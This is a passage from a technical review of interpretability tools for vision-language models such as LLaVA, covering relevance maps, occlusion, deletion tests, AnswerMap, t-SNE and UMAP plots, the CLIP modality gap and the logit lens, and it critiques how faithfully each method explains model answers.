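The heatmap for "yellow" uses the last row. The patch scores 0.25, of which 0.05 comes directly and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 comes through the word. An attention map of layer 2 would omit the route through the word, which carries most of the relevance.

The rule drops negative products, so a patch that made "yellow" less likely looks the same as a patch that did nothing. The update also has no term for the feed-forward networks, although they affect the gradients and do a lot of the processing in LLaVA.

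The rule is also one of several options. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (2023) rescales each row of its attention table to sum to 1. Doing that to $\bar A$ in the example would raise the patch's value from 0.25 to 1.0 and the word's only from 0.5 to 0.91, so the patch would score higher than the word without any change in the model.

Chefer and colleagues tested their maps on 10,000 questions about images by removing tokens in order of relevance. With the model LXMERT, accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant. This result is good evidence for the rule on LXMERT, but the models they tested are older than LLaVA and work differently.

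### Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and uncertainty

Grad-CAM, a widely used method that predates vision-language models, takes the features of a late layer, weights them by the gradient of the chosen output and adds them up. It needs only one forward and one backward pass. Chefer and colleagues adapted it to transformers by applying it to the heads of the last attention layer, which leaves out what happened in earlier layers.

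Integrated gradients deals with a different problem. When a model is almost certain, a small change to a pixel barely moves the output, so the gradient is close to zero even for a pixel that matters. The method therefore starts from a baseline image $x'$, often black, moves in small steps to the real image $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

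The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input image and the baseline image. They also depend on which baseline is chosen. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even when the question is about a black shirt.

Both methods explain the score of a particular answer. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (Gröpl, Jung and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the gradient of the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by its entropy, and scores each image token by the length of its gradient vector. Because the length has no sign, a bright region is one where a small change could raise or lower the model's certainty, and it need not support the answer the model gave.

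They used these maps to crop the image and gave the crops to the model as extra input. Accuracy on V\* Bench rose from 46.1% to 56.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 47.6% to 67.5% for InternVL-3.5. The regions therefore contained useful evidence, but these gains don't show that the model used it in its first answer, since a crop would help most if the model had ignored the right region.

### Occlusion and redundant evidence

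Occlusion needs no gradients. The software hides one patch, runs the model again and records the change. Probability is a poor scale for this when the model is nearly certain, so it is better to use the margin, the gap in log-probability between the answer and its closest competitor:

$$\Delta_i = m(x) - m(x_{\setminus i}),\qquad m(x) = \log p(\text{answer}\mid x) - \log p(\text{competitor}\mid x)$$

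Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image without patch $i$, and the competitor stays the same in both runs. With only two possible answers, a fall in the margin from 7 to 5 lowers the probability from 99.9% to 99.3%, which would be almost invisible on a heatmap of probabilities.

Unlike a gradient, occlusion measures the effect of an actual change to the image, but it measures only one change at a time. Suppose a picture shows two identical buses and the user asks whether there is a bus in it. The margin for "yes" is 4 if at least one bus is visible and −3 if neither is. Hiding either bus alone leaves the margin at 4, so both buses score zero and the map is blank, even though hiding both would lower the margin by 7 and change the answer.

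Real images contain plenty of redundancy even without duplicate objects. A model could recognise a stop sign from its colour, its shape or the word on it. Hiding pairs of patches would catch some of these cases, but LLaVA's grid has 165,600 pairs. Another solution is the Shapley value, which averages a patch's effect over every order in which the software could remove the patches. Each bus would then score 3.5. A full grid has too many orders to try them all, so the software can only sample them.

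Hiding larger pieces takes fewer model runs and detects more of the evidence that appears in several places, since a block big enough to cover both buses gets the full 7. But the map can't show where in the block the evidence was. Because hiding small pieces can miss repeated evidence, a blank occlusion map is weak evidence that a model ignored the image, and readers should hide the whole image before concluding that it did.

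### Interactions between words and regions

None of these scores shows whether a region mattered because of a particular word. MultiViz has a display for this. Liang and colleagues count a word $w$ and a part of the image $v$ as interacting if the model's output cannot be split into a part that depends only on the word and a part that depends only on the image. Their test is the mixed second derivative:

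$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 f(w,v)}{\partial w\,\partial v}\right]^2 > 0$$

For the additive function $f = 3w + 2v$, the derivative with respect to $w$ is 3, whatever the image contains. Differentiating 3 with respect to $v$ gives zero, so $w$ and $v$ do not interact. For the product $f = wv$, the first derivative is $v$ and the second is 1, so the word's effect depends on the image, as one would expect from a model that uses "birds" in a question to find birds in a photograph.

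To draw the heatmap, the software takes the gradient of the output with respect to the vector for "birds", adds up the gradient's components, and takes the gradient of that sum with respect to every pixel. In one example, the heatmap highlights all the birds. However, adding up the components can hide an interaction, because a positive effect in one component may cancel a negative effect in another.

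Liang and colleagues describe second-order gradients as necessary and sufficient for recovering interactions, which is true for smooth functions but not for every neural network. For example, suppose a model computes $f = \max(0, w + v - 1)$, where $w$ and $v$ are 1 if a word and an image region are present and 0 if they are absent. The output is 1 only if both are present, which is an interaction, but the mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists. The result also depends on the output scale. If the effects of a word and a region add up in the model's raw scores, converting those scores into probabilities will introduce an interaction. A display should therefore state whether it differentiates raw scores or probabilities.

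### One truck, two answers

Stan and colleagues used relevance maps to compare how much an answer depends on the text and on the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes both when asked whether a garbage truck's door was open and when asked whether it was closed. Most of the relevance for "open" and "closed" was in the text. For "yellow" in the shirt example, most of it was in the image, and rephrasing the question didn't change the answer. They conclude that the model is easier to manipulate when the text has more relevance than the image.

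That may be right, but the two cases also differ in whether the model could have copied its answer from the question. It could have copied "open" and "closed" if those words were in the questions, as the replies suggest, but it could not have copied "yellow". A copied word will probably have high text relevance even when the model has used the image to decide whether to copy it. The contradiction between the "open" and "closed" answers is therefore stronger evidence than text relevance that the model did not use the picture carefully, since careful use would not lead to both.

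The comparison also depends on how the software summarises the scores. If 576 image tokens have a relevance of 0.001 each and 10 text tokens have 0.02 each, the image has the higher total and the text has the higher average.

In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) measured reliance on the image more directly by blurring images completely and recomputing the probability of the original answer. The case study took its images from MMVP, a set of pictures that CLIP has trouble telling apart. On that set, blurring lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in 25.3% of the samples, and by 30% to 70% in another 16.3%. So LLaVA often answers MMVP questions with little help from the image. One more run with a fully blurred version of the truck image would show whether it did so in that case.

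The choice of word matters for any map of a longer answer. When LLaVA attributes a painting to Leonardo da Vinci, the picture helps to determine the beginning of the name, but the remaining pieces ("ardo", "da", "V", "inci") follow from the text. A relevance map for "inci" would fall on the text even if the model had recognised the painting perfectly. Xing and colleagues therefore compute, for each token $a_t$ of the answer,

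$$\text{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid \text{image}) - \log P(a_t \mid \text{blurred image})$$

with the question and the preceding words held fixed. They leave out the first token, which often decides how the sentence will continue, and explain only the tokens with the highest values.

### A causal graph from attention weights

LVLM-Interpret can also draw a graph that supposedly shows which image tokens caused an answer word. It uses CLEANN, a method from *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023). For the answer word "yellow", Stan and colleagues used the 50 image tokens with the most attention at one head as the graph's nodes. CLEANN multiplies the last layer's attention table by its own transpose ($AA^\top$) to estimate how strongly the tokens' outputs vary together, then converts the result into correlations.

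It then looks for correlations that disappear once it accounts for other tokens. For tokens $i$ and $j$ and a third token $k$, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{ij\cdot k} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{ik}\rho_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ik}^2)(1-\rho_{jk}^2)}}$$

Suppose a sleeve patch has a correlation of 0.42 with "yellow" and 0.6 with a collar patch, and the collar patch has a correlation of 0.7 with "yellow". Since 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0, the partial correlation between the sleeve and "yellow", controlling for the collar, is zero, and the algorithm removes their direct link. A similar procedure gives some of the remaining links a direction and leaves others undecided. CLEANN then searches outwards from "yellow" along the graph for the smallest set of tokens that would change the answer if hidden.

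Calling such a graph causal requires several assumptions. The tokens must behave like variables in a linear model with normally distributed noise. Each token must be independent of everything except its own effects, given its direct causes (the causal Markov condition). Every independence must come from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. Causality researchers call this last condition "faithfulness", which is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation. Rohekar and colleagues also assume that the training sequences came from causal processes of this kind, and that each token's output in the last layer uniquely represents that token.

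They point out that training a model to fill in masked words satisfies the last assumption. LLaVA's language model was instead trained to predict the next token, so its output at each position has to identify the following token, not the one at that position. The image tokens fit the assumption even less well, because the model doesn't use the last layer's outputs at the image positions to produce "yellow". The attention weights between image patches in that layer can't affect the answer, so CLEANN is using weights with no effect on the answer to decide which patches to connect.

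Even if every assumption held, the theorem by Rohekar and colleagues would describe the process that generated the sequence, not the calculation that produced the model's answer. Their best practical evidence comes from hiding words in film reviews of 60 tokens, where their method, CLEANN, needed an average of 3.5 tokens to explain a classifier's verdict, while a search guided by attention weights needed 13.1. They also tested it on film recommendations. Stan and colleagues extended the method to LLaVA and displayed the explaining tokens for "yellow", but they did not measure how often hiding such tokens changes LLaVA's answers. Until someone does, the graph is best treated as a list of patches to test by hiding them.

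### Deletion, insertion and their controls

In deletion tests, researchers often remove pixels in many small steps, from highest score to lowest. They record the probability of the answer after each step and take the area under the curve. A lower area is better, because removing the pixels that matter most should make the probability drop early. Insertion tests start from an image without useful detail and restore the pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better. These tests have been standard for image classifiers for years, but *CAMAL* notes that recent work on training attention had not used them.

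Xing and colleagues ran both tests on vision-language models. They kept only the questions that the models could not answer without the image, which left 35% of MMVP, and scaled the results so that the intact image scores 1 and the blurred one scores 0. The table gives their MMVP scores. Iterated integrated attributions is a method related to integrated gradients.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, deletion (lower is better) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, insertion (higher is better) | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, deletion | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, insertion |
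|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 |
| Relevance maps (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.778 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| Optimised mask (Xing and colleagues) | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the relevance maps did worst on both tests, and did so again on the three other sets of questions. The truck case used this model and method, so the result is a reason to trust those maps less. On LLaVA-OneVision, however, relevance maps beat iterated integrated attributions on both tests, and beat Grad-CAM on insertion but not on deletion.

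The winning method has an unfair advantage because it optimises the quantities that the tests measure. It searches for a mask where hiding the marked pixels lowers the answer's score and showing only those pixels raises it, with penalties for large or ragged masks. Its scores show how well a map can do on these tests, but they are weak evidence that its maps are the most faithful in any broader sense.

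The usual control for a deletion test is a random region of equal size, as in the test by Zhu and colleagues. But the region's shape also matters. Seventy-two patches scattered over LLaVA's grid hide about an eighth of each object and leave most objects recognisable, while 72 patches in one block can cover a whole person. A map that highlights compact regions will therefore beat scattered patches even if it places those regions arbitrarily. A better control is the map's own region, moved elsewhere in the image with its shape unchanged.

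*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) uses controls of this sort to test attention heads. On pictures arranged in a two-by-two grid, it compares cutting a set of heads off from one cell with cutting them off from another cell of the same size. For multiple-choice questions about what a photograph shows, it cuts the heads off from the whole image, once with a matching photograph and once with a photograph of something that isn't among the options. It then subtracts the second drop in probability from the first. General damage from the cut should affect both drops and cancel out.

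The second drop was close to zero, so the subtraction changed little. This is probably because the model already gives the "right" answer a low probability when the picture shows something else, so the probability cannot fall much further. A control task works better if the model already does well on it. The paper also reports a control question that the model could answer from the text alone. With this control, attention-sink heads, whole layers and other sets that should not matter scored 0.002 to 0.010, compared with 0.112 for the heads under study.

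### Images unlike anything in training

Every method that hides part of an image must fill the gap with something, and a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike almost all of the model's training images. If the answer changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the square itself. A black rectangle over a shirt, for example, could change the answer from "yellow" to "black", which would make the covered area look important for the wrong reason.

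Blurring keeps the image closer to a natural photograph but leaves some information behind, such as the average colour, which matters if the question is about colour. When Xing and colleagues replaced their blurred baseline with random noise, their insertion score on MMVP fell from 0.811 to 0.696, and with a blank image it fell to 0.644. Their deletion score changed much less, rising from 0.366 to 0.381 with noise and 0.407 with a blank image. The choice of filler can therefore matter more than the choice between some of the methods in the table, so a result that holds for only one filler is weak evidence.

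Hiding image tokens after the encoder avoids leaving a visible hole in the image. But the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so neighbouring tokens may still hold some of what the hidden ones contained.

### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't involve hiding parts of the image. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap explains what a model has learned, it should change when the weights are randomised. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, which many people liked for its crisp pictures, produced almost the same maps for a partly randomised network. Its maps mainly showed the edges in the image, which a viewer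 could easily mistake for evidence about the model.

Later work questioned how much the test can show. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the results came from Adebayo and colleagues' choice of tasks rather than from the methods. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, for example, almost any network will produce a map of that object. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Their strong activations still shape the map, so even a good explanation should change only to a limited extent. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can score well.

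The test is still useful for catching bad methods, because a map that doesn't change when random values replace the model's learned weights can't be explaining the model. Passing the test proves much less, since a map of noise would also pass if the noise depended on the weights.

### When methods disagree

Gröpl and colleagues give an example in which two maps highlight different parts of a table for the same question. The attention map spreads over the wrong region, and the model answers "6" when given a crop of that region. The entropy-gradient map highlights the right row, and the model gives the correct answer, "696", when given that crop. The second map is better for finding useful evidence, but the first could be more informative for someone who wants to know why the model went wrong.

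Some maps disagree because their methods measure different things. In the example of the two buses, occlusion gives both a score of zero because neither is necessary. A method that shows the model one bus at a time gives both a high score because either is sufficient. A gradient method might give a higher score to whichever bus the model detects with slightly less confidence. Each map could accurately show what its method measures, but an average of the maps would have no clear interpretation.

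Other disagreements mean that at least one map is wrong, and there is no general ranking of methods to settle them. The relevance maps came last on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but in the comparison below, which uses a newer model, they are the best of the methods that need access to the weights. A practical way to settle a disagreement is to hide a region where the maps' predictions differ and check which prediction was right.

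### AnswerMap: showing the model one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* builds a heatmap from the model's answers to new questions. The software cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips. It shows each strip to the model on its own, asks whether the thing in the user's query is present and records the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The score of a cell is the product of the probabilities for its row and its column:

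$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If a row has a probability of 0.9 and a column 0.8, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. The method needs only the probabilities of the first token of the model's reply, not the model's weights, so it also works on closed models whose interfaces return those probabilities.

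The multiplication can highlight the wrong regions, a known drawback. If the query matches one object at the top left and another at the bottom right, the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all score high. The map then also highlights the top right and bottom left corners, where there is no matching object.

The paper tests its maps on Qwen3-VL-4B in two ways. In the agreement test, the model has to point at an object that the query describes. The score is the chance that the map ranks the cell containing the model's point above a random cell, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the deletion test, the software greys out the eight highest-scoring cells, an eighth of the image, and counts how many correct answers change. The agreement scores below come from 800 descriptions of objects in photographs. The deletion results come from TextVQA, which asks about text in images,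 and GQA, which asks about objects and their relations.

| Method | Runs per map | Agreement with the model's own pointing | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 16 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| AnswerMap, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 combined | 16 | 0.853 | 52.3% | – |
| Occlusion, 8 by 8 | 65 | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance maps | 1 | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
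| Attention, best layer | 1 | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | – | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The agreement scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. The strips address the question "is it here?" and the pointing addresses "where is it?", so the two should agree in any model that recognises the object. An unrelated object detector might agree with the pointing just as well. Attention scores below chance largely because of attention sinks, and the paper averages over the heads of a layer. A map from a few well-chosen heads, like those that Park and colleagues identified, might have scored much higher.

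The deletion results are stronger evidence because they concern the answers the model originally gave. Hiding AnswerMap's region changed more than six times as many TextVQA answers as hiding a random one, and a blurred filler gave almost the same figure as a grey one (54.0%). But a random region will often miss the text. Hiding other text in the same image would be a stricter control and would show whether the map finds the text that matters for the question or just any text.

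AnswerMap leads occlusion by only a few questions on Qwen3-VL-4B (fewer than 20) and by less than one percentage point on the three other models (51.1% against 50.3%, 45.8% against 45.0%, and 50.4% against 50.0%). Its real advantage is that it gets about the same result with a quarter of the runs. These figures don't show that it is more faithful than occlusion.

One of the paper's checks also makes the deletion figures harder to interpret. It separates questions that needed the image from those whose answer stayed the same when the whole image was removed. Hiding AnswerMap's region changed 57.4% of the answers in the first group, but also 22.0% in the second. The model could give the second group's answers without the image, so lost evidence can't fully explain why they changed. The model may have read other text nearby once the right text was hidden. Hiding random cells changed only 2.4%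 of the second group's answers, which suggests that a grey patch alone doesn't explain the changes.

The larger doubt is about what the map explains, because the model's answer plays no part in producing it. The software gives the model only the query and a strip, so the map would be identical if the model had answered "blue" instead of "yellow". It therefore can't show why the model gave one answer and not another, which a relevance map is at least meant to do.

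A model asked about the colour of the dog in the picture with the dog and the pillow might mistakenly take the colour from the pillow. It would presumably still recognise a dog when shown a strip with a dog in it, so AnswerMap would highlight the dog. The map would look right even though the answer came from the pillow.

The paper's experiments with thinner strips support the same conclusion. On a separate set of 296 examples, a measure of agreement fell from 1.46 with six strips in each direction to 1.14 with eight and 0.22 with forty, where a random map scores about zero. The original answer can't depend on how many strips the image is later cut into. The map instead records how much the model can recognise in each strip, which changes with the strip's width.

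In one of the paper's tests, the map does seem to show which regions led the model to wrong answers. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture, the model wrongly answered yes 223 times. Hiding AnswerMap's region reversed 69.5% of these answers, while hiding a random region reversed 11.2%. The named object was absent from these pictures, so a map that only located the object could not have produced this result. Most likely, something in those regions resembles the object and misled the model both in the strip and in the full image.

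AnswerMap therefore seems to describe the original answer well when the model recognises the same thing in a strip as in the whole picture, and badly when the answer came from somewhere else. Users can't tell from the map which case applies.

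## Displays of internal representations

Heatmaps show where in an image a model may have found its evidence, but not what the model represents there. To study that, researchers display the model's hidden states. They can record every number inside an open model and still not know what the numbers mean. For this reason, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box" to "black box" in the Harvard interview *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. Scatter plots, word read-outs and feature galleries all leave out most of the numbers to make hidden states readable.

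### Scatter plots

A scatter plot of hidden states has one point per token. In VL-InterpreT every hidden state has 768 entries, which the software has to reduce to two coordinates. It uses t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a method that tries to keep neighbours together. For two hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$, t-SNE computes how strongly $j$ counts as a neighbour of $i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

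The value $\sigma_i$ sets how far the neighbourhood of $i$ extends. The software chooses it separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets as the "perplexity". It then computes the similarities between points in the plot and moves those points until the similarities match those in the original data as closely as it can.

Suppose a patch has three other patches at distances 1, 2 and 5, and $\sigma_i$ is 1. Their shares are 0.818, 0.182 and 0.000005. If the third patch moved from distance 5 to distance 50, its share would still be practically zero, so the plot would barely change. This is why the distance between two clusters in a t-SNE plot is weak evidence of how far apart they really are.

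The size of a cluster is unreliable too. If every distance in one cluster is ten times larger than in another, $\sigma_i$ is also ten times larger and the shares are the same. *t-viSNE* (2020) shows this with three clusters of different spread, which t-SNE draws at roughly the same size. Its interface lets users colour or resize the points by their original density, which restores some of the missing information.

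A plot may even show well-separated clusters when the data has hardly any. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE result unchanged, because the constant cancels in the formula above. For example, if points are 1 apart within each of two groups and 3 apart between the groups, adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76. The silhouette score, which measures cluster separation on a scale from −1 to 1, falls from 0.67 to 0.004, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot for both datasets.

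This could easily happen with hidden states. Adding a constant to all the squared distances is equivalent to giving each vector a large component that no other vector shares, and vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries have enough dimensions to come close to this. Bergam and colleagues also started with 200 equidistant points and, by changing the distances very slightly, produced plots with completely different shapes.

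They could also destroy two clear clusters by adding a single point at the average of the data. In many dimensions, points in a cloud tend to be about equally far from one another, but their average is only about 0.7 times that distance from each of them, so the added point becomes a close neighbour of every other point. Outliers can also be hidden, because t-SNE can't draw one point far away from all the rest and often puts it inside an ordinary cluster. Visual attention sinks, which have extreme values in a few entries of their hidden states, might well be hidden in this way.

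Some evidence is more favourable to t-SNE. Earlier proofs, reviewed by Bergam and colleagues, established that it shows clusters when the data has round, well-separated ones. Their own counterexample also keeps the order of each point's neighbours. A plot is therefore a reasonable source of guesses about which tokens are similar, provided someone then checks the distances between the original vectors.

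UMAP, the main alternative to t-SNE, connects each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls connected points together and pushes other pairs apart. Its plots are often tidier, but Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, show that neither method preserves the distances between points well, and that two less common methods, densMAP and UMATO, do better. People overestimate how well UMAP preserves structure. For example, *AEye* (2024), a browser for image collections, uses it because of "its ability to preserve the data's local and global structure". *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises users to confirm by experiment anything they find in a UMAP plot.

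Researchers commonly misuse these plots to draw conclusions about relationships between clusters. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers to establish how often this happens, interviewed researchers about why, and attribute it mainly to limited knowledge of the methods. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that people commonly interpret distances between clusters in projections that don't preserve them.

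VL-InterpreT computes a separate t-SNE plot for every layer, which makes positions hard to compare between layers. The t-SNE objective depends only on the distances between plotted points, so a plot, its mirror image and any rotation of it are equally good. If the word "plants" is on the left at layer 10 and on the right at layer 11, the model may have changed how it represents the word, or the second plot may only be flipped or rotated. Listing the word's ten nearest neighbours at each layer, computed from the full vectors, would be a better way to follow it through the model.

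When a user selected "plants" at layer 11, the tool marked the closest image patch among all its stored examples, and this patch showed plants in a different picture. Aflalo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the concept similarly in text and images. The paper doesn't specify whether the tool measures closeness in the 768 dimensions or in the plot, and only closeness in the 768 dimensions would support the conclusion. One well-chosen word is also weak evidence. The tool removes common function words and background patches before it draws the plot, which probably makes the remaining points look better organised than the model's full set of hidden states.

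### The gap between images and text

Plots that combine images and text have a further complication, which researchers have studied most closely in CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training pulls the vector of an image towards the vector of its caption and away from other captions. One might expect a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" to end up side by side. Instead, *Mind the Gap* (2022) found CLIP's image vectors and text vectors in two completely separate regions. Researchers usually measure this gap as the distance between the two averages, as *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) does:

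$$\|\Delta\| = \left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\right\|$$

where $v_i$ and $t_i$ are the vectors for images and texts, all scaled to length 1.

A projection can make the gap between images and text look more important than it is. Suppose the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) is 0.5 between a dog photograph and most other photographs, and 0.3 between the dog photograph and its own caption. For vectors of length 1, these similarities give distances of 1.00 and 1.18. The caption is only 18% further away, but if there are many photographs, they will make up nearly all of the dog photograph's nearest neighbours. The plot will then show images and text as separate clusters with empty space between them. A viewer might conclude that CLIP cannot connect the two, even though it would still choose the correct caption over a bus caption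 with a similarity of 0.15.

A projection can also hide a gap between image and text vectors. If every image vector has a value of 0.1 in one particular direction and every text vector has −0.1, the sign of that value separates the two perfectly. But the difference adds only 0.04 to the squared distance between an image vector and a text vector, and the squared distance between two unrelated vectors of length 1 is typically about 2. t-SNE or UMAP could therefore mix the text with the images.

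*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports the measured gap between image and text vectors alongside a UMAP plot. A learned linear adjustment of the text vectors reduced the gap on three datasets and slightly increased it on a fourth. The plot shows one of the datasets where the gap shrank, so a reader who saw only the plot would miss the increase.

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* found that encoders with random weights already put their outputs into separate narrow cones, so the gap exists before training. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed this and other suspected causes in a simulation and still found a gap at the end of training, which it attributes to the contrastive training itself. Some of the evidence comes from three-dimensional toy models, which may be a poor guide to CLIP, since *On the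 modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments in which no gap arose in low dimensions.

The gap isn't necessarily a fault either, so two separate clusters in a plot are poor grounds for calling a model badly aligned. *Mind the Gap* improved CLIP's performance on several tasks by widening the gap. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), most attempts to remove the gap by shifting the averages or deleting a few directions made it harder to match images with text. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that the gap doesn't make comparisons between images unreliable. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but performance on new tasks did not improve as steadily.

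Some projections are designed for this kind of data. In *ModalChorus*, Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2024) try to preserve the distances between images and between texts, but only the rank order of the distances from images to texts. A caption can then appear near the images it matches best, even though it is far from all of them in the model. In their main example, images for the prompt "waterlily pond by Monet" cluster around the concept "bridge", which CLIP associates strongly with Monet. They warn against placing a prompt in the middle of its images, because users would assume that the images match the prompt. Their own map poses a milder form of this risk, because it also shows text and images closer together than they are in the model.

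Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AKRMap*, deal with a different task. Each point in their map is a pair, a prompt with the image generated from it, and the colour shows a score such as CLIPScore, which measures how well the two match. In a t-SNE plot, pairs with high and low scores often land on top of each other, and a smooth coloured map then shows a misleading average. AKRMap estimates the score at any place $x$ on the map from the scores $s_k$ of the pairs around it,

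$$\hat s(x) = \frac{\sum_k K(x-y_k)\,s_k}{\sum_k K(x-y_k)}$$

where $y_k$ is the position of pair $k$ and $K$ gives nearby pairs more weight. It trains the projection to make these estimates accurate while also keeping neighbours together. For one score based on human preferences, the average error on new pairs was about 43% lower than with t-SNE.

That makes the colours more trustworthy, but not necessarily the positions. When the AKRMap team left out the training on scores, the errors were almost the same as with the older methods, so nearly all the improvement comes from arranging pairs by score. Two pairs may therefore be close together because they have similar scores rather than similar content. The team acknowledges that AKRMap may preserve neighbourhoods less well than traditional methods. AKRMap also can't show the gap between images and text, because each pair is a single point.

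### Reading image tokens as words

The logit lens translates a hidden state into words. At the last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by a large matrix with one row for every vocabulary entry, which gives each entry a score called a logit. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed doing the same with hidden states from earlier layers. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to image tokens. For the hidden state $h$ of an image token at some layer, the probability of word $w$ is

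$$p(w\mid h) = \frac{\exp(u_w\cdot h)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k\cdot h)}$$

where $u_w$ is the row for word $w$.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words and a patch gave "bus" a logit of 5, "road" 3 and "the" 2. The probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the display would label the patch "bus". With a real vocabulary, the top word often has a low probability, so some displays use a word's rank instead. *Encoded but Unused* defines the rank of a word as one plus the number of words with a higher logit. One of its examples shows the readings at every layer for patches sampled from a plate. The early layers give nothing useful, but from the middle layers onwards the patches translate to "plate", "white" and "round".

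It is a little surprising that the last layer turns image patches into readable words, because a model like LLaVA is trained to write answers and not directly to name image patches. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) point out in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* that the training signal at the last layer is exactly zero for image tokens. The readable words are a by-product of the model processing images and text with the same weights, so another model may not produce them.

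Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025) provided the starting point for much of this work in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They found that LLaVA's image tokens become easier to read as words in later layers, and that the words tend to match what is at the corresponding place in the image. Removing an object's tokens lowered the model's accuracy at identifying the object by more than 70%. This is the more important result, because it shows that the model needs the information at those positions, while the words alone would show only that the information is there.

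Later results are more mixed. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) decoded the image patches of a bus into words in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and found the words less meaningful in the original model than after its own method had refined the image tokens. *LatentLens* lists word fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese tokens among the logit lens's typical outputs. A higher logit also doesn't reliably indicate a clearer description.

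The logit lens uses a matrix designed to predict the next word, so it may translate a patch into a word that would follow the object's name instead of the name itself. For one patch that shows a couch, it gives "potato", presumably because "potato" often follows "couch". A user who didn't know this might conclude that the model had mistaken the couch for food.

LatentLens avoids the problem by comparing the image token with the hidden states of words in actual phrases and displaying the closest phrases. For a patch on a church tower, it returned "large tower with clocks". Whole phrases are easier to understand, but they can suggest that the patch contains more detail than it does. LatentLens finds a closest phrase even for a patch that resembles none of them, so the display should show the similarity as well as the text.

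The logit lens can also produce a heatmap. The user chooses a word such as "bus", and the software colours each patch by the probability of that word. These maps have a weakness that the three-word example makes visible. If the hidden state were twice as long but pointed in the same direction, the logits would be 10, 6 and 4, and the probability of "bus" would rise from 0.84 to 0.98. Patches with unusually long vectors can therefore dominate the map. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki propose an alternative, angular relevance, which uses only the angle between the hidden state and the word's row:

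$$R(w,h) = \frac{u_w\cdot h}{\|u_w\|\,\|h\|}$$

Doubling the length of $h$ leaves this score unchanged, and the probabilities of other words play no part in it.

They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by turning each heatmap into an outline of the object that a phrase or class name refers to. The scores are the overlap between this outline and the correct one, as a percentage of the total area they cover.

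| Test set | Logit lens | Angular relevance |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, validation | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| RefCOCO+, validation | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| RefCOCOg, validation | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| ImageNet-S50 | 28.8 | 36.9 |

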